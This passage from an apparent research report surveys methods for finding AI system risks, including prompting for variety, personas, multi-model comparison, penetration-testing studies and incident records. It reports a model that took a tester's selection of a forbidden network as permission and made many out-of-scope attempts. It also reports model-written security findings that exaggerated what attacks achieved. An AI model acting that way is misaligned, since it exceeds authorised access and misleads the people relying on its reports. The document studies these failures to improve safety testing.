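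In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as direct requests, as measured with embeddings. Its advantage over asking for a plain list was sometimes small. When people rated pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), the average was 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for verbalized sampling.

Later work suggests that most of the benefit may come from asking for a list, rather than from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared lists with and without probabilities on simple questions with many right answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, plain lists covered 92.8% of the right answers and lists with probabilities covered 87.2%. With a small Llama model, lists with probabilities did slightly better. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models,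 including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, and found that plain lists often beat every earlier method they tried, including verbalized sampling and persona prompts. They tuned the length of the lists, which may explain part of the difference from Zhang and colleagues' results.

Geng and colleagues' own method picks among the model's options at random instead of letting the model choose. The model names a series of decisions that will shape the answer and lists options for the first. A random number generator picks one, the model lists options for the next decision given that pick, and so on. On open-ended chat requests, about 55 answers that Claude Opus 4.8 produced this way were as varied as 256 from plain lists. Geng and colleagues counted only answers of roughly the usual quality or better, so nonsense could not raise the variety score.

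For the bill-paying agent, the decisions might be who sends a message, what the agent misunderstands and who loses money. With five options for each, there are 125 combinations. If "another company's AI agent" is one of the five senders, random selection will include a second agent in about a fifth of the scenarios, even if the model would hardly ever mention one unprompted. But random selection can't pick that option if the model leaves it off the list of senders.

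Prompts also don't seem to recover all the variety lost in training. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restored parts of trained models to their state before instruction and preference training. The restored models gave a wider range of correct answers than the unmodified ones, even when both were prompted with verbalized sampling.

In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied verbalized sampling to something close to risk identification. They gave a language model ordinary computer tasks and had it propose harms an agent might cause by accident, along with small changes to the instructions that would make each harm more likely. In one case, an agent that was supposed to create a single restricted account turned on password login for the whole machine. After repeated refinement, up to 72.5% of the proposals for operating-system tasks led Claude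 4.5 Haiku to do something harmful, so many of the proposed harms were real possibilities. However, the model worked from templates of common harms, and the success rate does not show which harms it never proposed.

### Personas and step-by-step ideas

A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a particular kind of person. Step-by-step idea generation has it write short titles, revise them to be bolder and more different from one another, and then describe each idea. *Examining and Addressing Barriers to Diversity in LLM-Generated Ideas* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) combined the two methods and provides the best evidence that narrow output is partly due to prompting. The researchers asked people and GPT-4o for ten fitness product ideas each. They excluded participants who spent more than a tenth of the session on other screens, because those people might have been using a chatbot.

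Deng and colleagues avoided embeddings because people word the same idea in many ways, while a model words different ideas in similar ways. They think this led earlier studies to exaggerate how much more varied people's ideas are than a model's. Instead, they had GPT-4o sort each idea by its area of fitness, the psychological need it met and the form of the product. These had 9, 9 and 10 categories respectively, giving 810 possible combinations. Each row of the table covers 830 ideas from 83 people or model sessions.

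| Source of ideas | Categories reached, out of 28 | Different combinations |
|---|---|---|
| People | 28 | 197 |
| People, step by step | 28 | 193 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | 22 | 83 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 27 | 152 |
| GPT-4o, personas | 27 | 193 |
| GPT-4o, personas and step by step | 27 | 248 |

The combined method produced 26% more combinations than people did. Deng and colleagues explain this with two ideas from psychology. *Fixation* is the tendency of early ideas to constrain later ones. It affected people and the model about equally. Ten ideas from one person covered 8.4 combinations on average, and ten from one session covered 8.7. People and the model differed in what they call *knowledge partitioning*. Each person knows different things and so starts somewhere different, while every session with a model draws on the same knowledge. The first ideas of ten people covered 9.2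 combinations, compared with 5.9 for the first ideas of ten sessions.

Giving each session a different person's first idea did not make the model's next nine ideas more varied. Deng and colleagues got more variety by using personas drawn at random from a large public set, which included a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding and an award-winning ink chemist. In a slightly larger sample, these random personas produced 210 combinations, while personas based on fitness entrepreneurs produced 164. An ink chemist has no special insight into fitness, and Deng and colleagues think the persona instead acts as a cue that leads the model to draw on a different part of its existing knowledge.

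Each persona also made its own session narrower, but the step-by-step method offset this. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that in 57 of 100 pairings of a persona with an opinion question, the model gave the same answer all 50 times. A team that wants variety should therefore use many personas once each instead of one persona many times. Even then, the answers may vary less than people's would, as with the simulated security experts who disagreed less than human ones.

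The 26% advantage drops to about 10% for groups of ten sessions or ten people. Deng and colleagues also requested all ten ideas at once in the step-by-step prompts, but one by one in the other prompts. When they kept the one-by-one format, adding the steps to personas produced a smaller gain. They did not measure the quality of the ideas, and they used GPT-4o, an old model, both to generate the ideas and to sort them.

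For risk identification, the categories may matter more than the combinations. GPT-4o missed 6 of the 28 categories in 830 ideas with the ordinary prompt but only one with the combined method, so better prompts recovered at least five of the six apparent blind spots. Two of the 28 are labels for ideas with no particular fitness area or psychological need, so a missing category isn't always a missing kind of product. People still reached every category, and the model's lead came from combining familiar elements in more ways. On a risk list, that could mean more scenarios but no new threat models.

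### Debate among copies of one model

In a debate, each copy of a model gives an answer, reads the others' answers and revises its own, usually over several rounds. This can help with a reasoning problem, where the goal is to agree on one right answer. Early agreement is less useful for a list of risks, since the copies may drop an unusual item just because only one of them raised it.

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied how the arrangement of groups of language-model agents affects the variety of their ideas. They collected more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics, mostly from copies of DeepSeek-V3 with assigned roles. For each arrangement, they ran 50 separate discussions on every topic, each ending in one proposal. They measured variety with the *Vendi score*, which estimates how many effectively different items a set contains.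 The score agreed with experts 87% of the time on which set was more varied.

Groups of junior researchers without a leader scored 8.08 for variety. Groups of experts from different fields scored 4.65, the lowest of the five arrangements, so a simulated lawyer, engineer and psychologist won't necessarily produce more varied ideas than a group with less impressive titles. Groups with a senior leader were about as narrow as groups with no roles. Chen and colleagues blame the combination of expertise and hierarchy. Seniority alone doesn't explain the narrowness, because senior personas produced more variety than junior ones when all the agents talked as equals. The interdisciplinary groups' proposals scored higher for quality than the junior groups' (8.50 against 7.88 out of 10), but the judge was a language model, DeepSeek-V3.

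Adding agents did little to increase the variety of ideas. As groups grew from three agents to seven, the Vendi score (a measure of diversity) divided by the number of agents fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the score itself rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Changing the order of work helped more, and groups began with the most varied ideas when the agents wrote privately before reading one another's work. Groups that were split into smaller subgroups kept up more serious criticism in the later rounds.

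Chen and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety comes mainly from how agents interact, not from a weakness in the models. Their results with GPT-5.1 fit this conclusion less well, because its proposals stayed in the same narrow region under every arrangement they tried. They also did not repeat the group-structure experiments on other kinds of task. Collecting separate lists of risks before any copy of a model sees another's would plausibly preserve variety, but this has not been tested.

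### Critics and safety leads

An assigned critic reads the current list and must say which items are weak and what is missing. AI teams already use a similar step to check work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this step makes a team of agents as careful as one agent working alone.

In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below a limit, but it was impossible to do both. In some runs, one agent did the whole job. In others, a manager agent divided it among eight coders, all running the same Claude model. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about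 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried three kinds of review: by separate agents, by the other coders and by the manager. They also tried telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these reliably closed the gap, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and have the manager write a safety document for everyone.

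Transcripts suggest two reasons for the gap between single agents and teams. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, so they saw fewer of its failures, and they more often did nothing about failures outside their own part. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task but much less in the news task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the outcome of each run when it labelled the transcripts, which could have biased its labels, though it had to support each one with a quotation.

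This study did not measure risk identification, because the instructions named the danger from the start, and all the models were Anthropic's. Its results still suggest a weakness in using critics to review risk lists. A critic who sees only the list can comment on what is there, while someone responsible for the whole system has a reason to examine how its parts work together. In the invented case, each company's agent might pass every check by itself, and the failure would appear only when it exchanged messages with the supplier's agent.

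### Pretending to disagree

Psychologists have studied a related question, whether a devil's advocate (someone assigned to argue against the group) works as well as a member who sincerely disagrees. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments that she and her colleagues ran with human participants.

In the first study, groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. Participants favoured a low amount. In some groups, another member argued for a high one, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The member's messages were scripted and were the same in both cases. Participants who faced the sincere dissenter then considered both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate thought of more reasons why they had been right.

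Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one the group knew believed the assigned position, one it knew did not, and one whose beliefs it did not know. Participants who heard the sincere dissenter thought of more solutions to a management problem, and more creative ones, than those who heard any of the devil's advocates. Even an advocate known to believe the position did not have the same effect when the group knew that the experimenter had assigned the role. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone playing a part because they have no prospect of changing that person's mind.

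An assigned critic could be better than none, even if it is worse than a sincere one. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that, in past research, groups with a devil's advocate performed better than groups that relied on experts without built-in conflict.

The arguments in Nemeth's experiments were identical, so the results show how listeners react to a role but not whether someone playing it thinks of fewer objections. This makes them most relevant to the staff who read a model's criticism. Staff may find it easy to dismiss an objection when they know they told the model to object, although nobody in these experiments was reading a model's output.

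An assigned critic may also lack the information needed to find what is missing. People who sincerely disagree have often seen something that the rest of the group has not. For example, a security engineer may object to a payment system after watching a similar one fail. When one copy of a model criticizes a list that another copy wrote, it has only the information the other copy had, unless somebody gives it more.

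### Three roles and one list

An invented example shows how to tell whether roles have added anything. A model first lists four risks for the bill-paying agent: it could leak private data, pay a fake invoice, obey malicious instructions in an email, or pay an invoice twice. Three copies of the model then read the list. One plays a critic who must attack it. Another plays an affected user, here the bookkeeper at a supplier waiting to be paid. The third plays an incident investigator who must work out how a payment went out without approval.

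The team sorts the suggestions by writing down each harm's cause, its route and who it affects. If all three match an item already on the list, the suggestion is a rewording. If only the details are new, it is a new scenario under an existing threat model. If the cause, the route or the kind of harm is different, it is a new threat model and counts as a new category.

| Role | Suggestion | Counts as |
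|---|---|---|
| Critic | The agent pays a criminal who sends a bogus bill | Rewording |
| Critic | The agent obeys instructions hidden in an attached invoice | New scenario |
| Critic | The owner stops checking payments because they are usually right | New threat model |
| Affected user | The agent reveals the supplier's bank details | New scenario |
| Affected user | The agent pays the supplier twice for one job | Rewording |
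| Affected user | The agent rejects a valid invoice and the supplier can't reach a person | New threat model |
| Investigator | A malicious email told the agent to pay | Rewording |
| Investigator | The owner approved the payment out of habit, without reading it | Rewording of the critic's third item |
| Investigator | Two agents each took the other's message as a person's approval | New threat model |

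The list has grown from 4 items to 13, but the number of threat models has grown only from 4 to 7. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a similarity score could easily hide this difference. The order of the roles also affects which one gets credit. If the investigator had gone before the critic, it would have been credited with finding the owner's careless approval. A fairer comparison gives every role the same original list and counts what only that role found.

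The roles may not account for all three new threat models. Another copy with no role might also have found them if simply asked for nine more risks, and Geng and colleagues' results show that it is hard to improve on asking for a plain list. The team should therefore also run that request several times and compare the results using the same blind method as for lists from people and models.

In this example, the investigator's role helped because it made the model start from a harm and work backwards, which led to a possibility the model could already describe. But a role can't supply a fact missing from both the model's training and its prompt. Suppose the supplier's software answers every billing question with "approved", and only the supplier's staff know this. A model playing the investigator might guess that some automatic reply was to blame, and the guess would be worth checking. It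 could also invent a convincing report of an incident that never happened.

Telling a model that it is an expert can make it less accurate. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that expert personas improved results in five of eight categories of open-ended tasks, including writing, but lowered scores in all four subject areas of the multiple-choice test MMLU. Shorter persona descriptions still lowered scores, but by less. The team would have to ask the supplier or look at the messages from earlier payments to learn how the supplier's software replies.

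## Using different models, people and incident records

A team that has tried every useful prompt can still bring in another model, a human expert or records of past accidents. Each helps only if it reveals risks that the first model missed. Nobody has directly measured how often that happens for the risks of AI systems. The closest evidence comes from software engineering, where researchers have studied shared mistakes since the 1980s, and from a recent experiment with security testers.

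### Separate teams, shared mistakes

In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program without consulting one another. A computer then runs all the versions and accepts the output most of them give. This protects against errors only if the versions go wrong on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

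Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed less than 1% of the tests. Given how often each program failed, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests if their failures had been independent. They failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, including two tests that eight programs failed.

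Students at different universities made the same mistakes, so shared teaching doesn't fully explain the overlap. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not once a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Some of its proponents criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had made inaccurate statements about their work.

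A repeat of the experiment with coding agents supports the original result. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave agents the same specification, and again ran a million tests on the resulting programs, which are the 48 mentioned earlier. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the tests, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. That ratio is smaller than the students', but it depends partly on how often single programs fail, so it doesn't show that agents' mistakes are less alike than people's.

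Voting among three of these programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed. Some of those groups never failed because at least two of their programs were perfect, rather than because their programs were different. Even so, extra versions still helped, although correlated errors reduced the benefit.

### What a different model adds

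Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much of the benefit remains. Twelve language models wrote programs for 224 problems from programming contests, in five programming languages and with three kinds of prompt. After discarding programs that failed basic tests, the researchers formed groups of three or five and counted a group as correct if a majority of its programs passed every test. They then compared the gain from voting with the gain that independent failures would have brought:

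effectiveness = (group's reliability − average member's reliability) / (reliability under independence − average member's reliability).

Suppose three programs each fail one test out of ten. None is fully correct alone, so the average member's reliability is 0. A majority vote gets every test right unless two or more programs fail the same one. With independent failures at this rate, the majority passes any one test 97.2% of the time and all ten about 75% of the time (0.972¹⁰). If only 33% of many such groups are fully correct, the effectiveness is 0.33 / 0.75, or 0.44.

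For groups of five programs, Nogueira and colleagues obtained these results.

| What the researchers varied | Effectiveness when all five shared it | Effectiveness when the group was mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped far more than changing the prompt. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and another for an unconventional solution, but the programs still tended to fail the same tests. Changing the prompt made a much bigger difference when Deng and colleagues asked models for fitness product ideas, probably because product ideas can vary freely, while a program has to produce one correct output.

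Mixed groups still realised less than half of the possible gain. Adding programs barely helped, since groups of three were almost as effective as groups of five. The choice of models mattered more. Groups of five that combined GPT-OSS and Gemini-2.0-flash, the pair whose failures overlapped least, reached an effectiveness of 0.69.

Effectiveness and reliability are different measures. Groups from a single model were correct more often than mixed groups (94% against 91%), because more of the strongest models' programs remained after the basic tests, so those models supplied more of the single-model groups. The most reliable pair of models reached 97%, while GPT-OSS alone reached 98%. A team that can afford only one model should choose the best one it can find before considering variety.

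Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how its contents were arranged. Two lists of risks could also look different but describe the same flaw. One might include duplicate payments and the other payments to the wrong supplier, when both result from an agent accepting whatever an invoice contains.

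Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. The overlap score rose from 2.04 to 3.39. But the highest possible score also rises with the number of tests, from 3 with ten to about 4.4 with twenty, so the real increase was smaller than it looks. The calculation of independence also treats all tests within a category as equally hard. Jo and colleagues found with exam questions that this assumption can make models look more alike than they are. Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models, partly because of cost, and many of the models they used are now old.

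### Why risk lists need pooling instead of voting

Majority voting works for a program because each input has one correct output, but a list of risks has no single correct entry, and the most useful item may be one that only one model thought of. Suppose three models each have an independent 20% chance of listing the risk that two agents approve each other's invoices. At least one model will list it 49% of the time, but a majority will do so only 10% of the time. A team that kept only risks listed by most models would usually discard this risk even when one of the models had found it.

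Pooling the lists keeps such items, but it also keeps each model's mistakes. Bank experts rejected about a third of the threats that one language-model tool proposed, and pooling several tools' lists would give them more to reject. Someone who knows the system has to check the pooled list. They should judge each item by whether the harm could happen in this system, not by how many models mentioned it, because several models can repeat the same error and one model can identify a real risk that the others miss.

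### What 40 penetration testers found

The penetration-testing experiment described earlier comes closer to risk identification. Yu and colleagues also counted the combined findings of each group of 20 testers, one group with a language model and one without.

| | With the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid findings per tester, on average | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Distinct weaknesses found by the group | 104 | 62 |
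| Weaknesses that only this group found | 58 | 16 |
| Testers who found weaknesses on internal machines | 13 | 3 |
| Testers who went outside the permitted area | 15 | 2 |
| Attempts outside the permitted area | 505 | 8 |

The two groups found 120 distinct weaknesses between them, including 46 that both groups found. The testers with the model found 87% of the total, and the human-only group found 52%. The testers with the model repeated one another more, with about 2.9 finds for each distinct weakness compared with 1.8 in the human-only group, but they made so many more finds that they still covered more weaknesses. For one group of organisations facing one network, a shared model appears to have widened coverage.

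The unassisted testers found 16 weaknesses that the testers using the model missed. Expert graders rated ten of these as high severity and one as critical. In this experiment, a company that gave every tester the model would have missed all 16.

It is less clear that the model caused those omissions. Two groups of 20 people with identical tools would also find somewhat different things, because they are different people with limited time. Yu and colleagues could probably check this with their existing data by splitting the assisted testers at random into two groups of ten and counting what each group missed that the other found. If ten unassisted testers added more to one of these groups than the other assisted group did, that would be good evidence that people working without the model contribute something different.

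The routes testers took into the network are more direct evidence of narrowing. Of the 13 assisted testers who reached internal systems, 12 got in through the same web application. Two unassisted testers got in through a network gateway. No assisted tester succeeded that way, and only one had a model that tried it, after the tester explicitly told it to. If the network's owner had heard only from the assisted testers and fixed the web application, the gateway would have remained open and unreported.

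Testers could widen the model's search by telling it to keep looking. In one case, the model reported that it had run out of possible attacks. The tester told it to continue, and it found another way in and reached internal machines. Another tester accepted a similar report and stopped. There is the same reason to doubt a model's statement that a list of risks is complete.

Checking the findings from the wider search also took more work. Reviewers examined 411 candidate findings from the assisted testers and rejected about a quarter. They examined 139 from the other group and, judging by the number accepted, rejected about a fifth. Some of the assisted reports exaggerated what an attack had achieved or named the wrong machine.

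The increase in testing outside the permitted area is a more serious drawback, although four testers accounted for 87% of the attempts. In one case, the model suggested a forbidden network as a next step, the tester selected it, and the model treated the choice as permission. Yu and colleagues recommend blocking such actions with network controls instead of relying on instructions or human supervision. A company that lets agents search its own products for weaknesses would need similar limits.

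Companies may also find it increasingly hard to recruit a group of people who work without language models. In a separate survey of 167 people with penetration-testing experience, nearly all of them in mainland China, 95% had used language models for this work in the past year. Of those who answered about analysing weaknesses and choosing what to attack, 93% used models for this in more than a quarter of cases. Hiring an outside expert therefore doesn't guarantee an independent opinion, because the expert may start by asking the same model the company uses.

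### Estimating what both groups missed

These counts can also illustrate *capture-recapture*, the ecologists' method described earlier for estimating a total from the overlap between two searches. The unassisted testers found 46 of the assisted group's 104 weaknesses, or 44%. If they also found 44% of all the weaknesses in the network, then their 62 findings are 44% of the total:

104 × 62 / 46 ≈ 140.

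Since the two groups found 120 between them, about 20 would remain. This calculation is only an illustration based on counts from Yu and colleagues, who made no such estimate.

The formula assumes that the second group is as likely to find a weakness the first group missed as one it found. In practice, some weaknesses are easier for everyone to find. Suppose a network has 100 obvious weaknesses, which each group has a 90% chance of finding, and 100 obscure ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each group finds 100 weaknesses, and 82 of them are the same. The formula then gives a total of about 122, but there are 200. The overlap is large because both groups found mostly obvious weaknesses, and this makes the search look nearly finished.

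Shared blind spots make the problem worse. As with the 10 invisible risks in the earlier example, the estimate leaves out every weakness that neither group could find, so it would still be 140 even if there were a thousand such weaknesses.

The experiment offers a small check on this. The same model also worked on the network alone, and the full catalogue of 128 weaknesses includes its findings. People found 120 of these, and only the model working alone found the other eight. It made 22 findings in total, so people had also found 14 of them. Using those figures instead gives an estimate of 120 × 22 / 14, or about 189. This estimate is very rough because there were so few findings. The model also kept investigating one application that at least one person had abandoned for a better target, which may explain some of the extra findings. But the gap between 140 and 189 shows how much the estimate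 can depend on who is searching.

Capture-recapture can also overestimate the total when two groups deliberately look in different places, or when reviewers count one weakness as two because the groups described it differently. The second error could be common in lists of risks, where the boundaries between items are less clear. For a company, low overlap is a better reason to keep searching than high overlap is to stop.

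### Using records of past accidents

Incident records can supply facts that neither the staff nor the model thought of. For example, the two hospital teams that overlooked omitted doses could have found them in their own hospitals' incident reports with almost no effort.

A language model can also use incident records to write new scenarios. *ICAT* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for accidents involving robots in homes, laboratories and factories. The researchers turned accident reports and safety guidance into short records, each describing how something goes wrong, what harm follows, how to prevent it and where the information came from. Given a setting and a type of robot, their software retrieves the five most similar records, and a language model adapts the danger to the objects in the scene. For example, if the guidance warns against putting wet food in hot oil, the model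 might write a scenario in which a kitchen robot drops frozen shrimp into a pan of hot oil.

Lai and colleagues compared five language models with and without the records. People judged whether each case was physically possible, and an embedding measure gave the number of clearly different cases as a share of the total.

| Average for five models | Without records | With records |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible cases | 26% | 14% |
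| Clearly different cases, as a share of the total | 0.59 | 0.70 |

All five models improved on both measures when they had the records. The average improvement was larger than the difference between any two models, so the records mattered more than the choice of model. Lai and colleagues also found that cases produced with the records matched the evidence better, but this is partly circular because they scored both sets of cases against those same records.

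This study is close to risk identification, since the models had to think of dangers for a given setting, but it did not measure coverage. The more varied and realistic cases might include risks that the models would otherwise have missed, or they might be better descriptions of familiar risks. Lai and colleagues also did not compare the five models' cases with one another. If every company's model retrieved the same five records, the companies' lists of risks could become both more accurate and more alike.

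The finished tests did expose an omission that several other AI systems shared. Lai and colleagues used 909 cases to test six video generators, which robot developers can use to simulate what will happen next. The generators received the starting scene and the robot's action, but not the outcome. Four of the six never fully reproduced a documented accident, even with eight attempts at each case. The best did so in 13.3% of cases. In many of the failures, the video showed the robot's dangerous action but no resulting harm.

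When the researchers added the accident to the instructions for 200 of the cases, each of the six generators showed it at least 84% of the time, although the standard for success was looser. Without that instruction, the generators rarely showed the accidents, so a team that looked for dangers by watching these simulations would have seen few of them, whichever generator it used.

Incident records are of limited use for risks that have never occurred. Only 42 of the 350 records in *ICAT* came from accident reports. The other 308 came from safety guidance, which may cover dangers missing from accident reports, but only if somebody has already recognised them. Three certified safety experts later reviewed 300 of the finished cases, and 16% failed at least one check, so even cases based on records need review.

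For the agent that pays a small firm's bills, there may be no record of two AI agents approving each other's invoices, but there are probably records of two clerks who each assumed the other had checked a payment. A search for AI incidents would miss those records, and a search that ranks records by how similar the setting is might miss them too. A team is more likely to find them if it searches older fields, such as accounting and aviation, for cases where people lost track of who was responsible. It also should not remove a risk from the list just because the records contain no example.

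### Tests by other companies and outside reviewers

Another company has staff, incident records and test scenarios that the developer lacks. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) says one aim was to help reveal gaps that a company might otherwise miss.

In the exchange, many of Anthropic's tests closely matched OpenAI's research agenda, and the weaknesses they found were generally in areas OpenAI was already working on. For example, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than OpenAI's o3 to cooperate with misuse. But some of Anthropic's tests covered subjects outside OpenAI's priorities, including whistleblowing, bizarre behaviour and conversations about spirituality and gratitude. OpenAI valued these tests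 mainly as further evidence that its models behave well in unusual situations.

OpenAI writes that this exchange of tests was meant to explore how models tend to behave, not to conduct full threat modelling. Neither company had to list risks for the other's products without seeing the other's list, so the exercise does not show how many risks each had missed.

Tests developed on one model can also make another model look safer than it is. OpenAI's red-teamers developed some of the test conversations by probing particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed them unchanged on Claude. Claude did well, but OpenAI points out that the conversations targeted weaknesses in other models. A team testing another company's model would learn more by using its own ideas about what to test and writing new attacks for that model.

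*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues for joint testing partly because it avoids blind spots unique to one company. This benefit is limited, because companies that share a blind spot could exchange all their tests without discovering it. The paper also proposes sharing information about incidents and near misses, which could help with risks that only one company has encountered so far. Fear of breaking competition law may discourage both kinds of cooperation, even when the fear is unfounded.

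The companies seem interested in working together more. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reports that the two companies came close to an agreement on further testing. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a joint body for safety standards by early 2027. Common standards could lead all three to test for risks that only one of them tests for now. But if the standards omit a risk, all three could miss it unless each company keeps looking for risks the standards don't cover.

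Independent reviewers don't have to be a company's competitors to question its reasoning. Anthropic released an independent review by METR alongside Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which found a very low but not negligible risk. A reviewer who starts with a finished report may focus on the threats it discusses. Asking the reviewer to list threats before reading the report would make omissions easier to see.

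### A practical order of work

These sources of ideas work best when a company keeps them separate for as long as possible. It could begin by giving several staff members, and ideally an outside expert, the same description of the new system and asking each to list risks alone, before seeing any ideas from a model or from one another. Deng and colleagues found that early ideas tend to constrain later ones, for both people and a model, so someone who has read a model's list may struggle to think beyond it. The company should also ask people who use the system or deal with its effects, such as a supplier's bookkeeper.

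The team would then give models from different companies the same description and have them work separately. Each model should make several lists of risks, because one run can miss a risk by chance. The team would save these lists before showing each model the combined list and asking what is missing. This order preserves a record of what each model finds unaided and still lets it build on the others' ideas.

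Next, the team would compare the combined list with incident records, including those of its own near misses and of accidents in older industries. A reviewer would then clean up the list using the blind method described earlier. The reviewer would keep the removed items in a separate file, with the reason for each removal, in case the product changes.

Finally, the team would record every source that found each risk, not just the first. Suppose the staff miss eight risks. One model finds seven of them, and a second model finds all eight. If the company records only the first source to find each risk, the second model appears to have added just one. A full record would show that the second model found all eight, so the company could drop the first model if it needed to save money. The team could also use the record to see which risks every model missed and calculate an all-miss rate for the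 risks that at least one source found.

Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, mostly on related tasks.

| Step | Closest evidence | What nobody has tested |
|---|---|---|
| People list risks first | Yu and colleagues: unassisted testers found 16 weaknesses that assisted testers missed | Whether people find more risks if they work before seeing a model's list |
| Different models add risks separately | Nogueira and colleagues: programs from different models shared fewer failures | Whether different models' risk lists have different omissions |
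| The team checks incident records | Lai and colleagues: records made cases more varied and more realistic | How many missed risks the records recover |
| The team records unique finds by source | Yu and colleagues: separate counts showed what each group added | Whether keeping such records leads to better tests |

Nobody has tested the whole procedure, but a company could try it on a product it released a year or two ago. It would give the original product description to several models and to staff who had not worked on the product, then compare their lists of risks with everything that has gone wrong since. The models may have learned about well-known failures from the news, so the fairest comparison would use incidents the company never made public.
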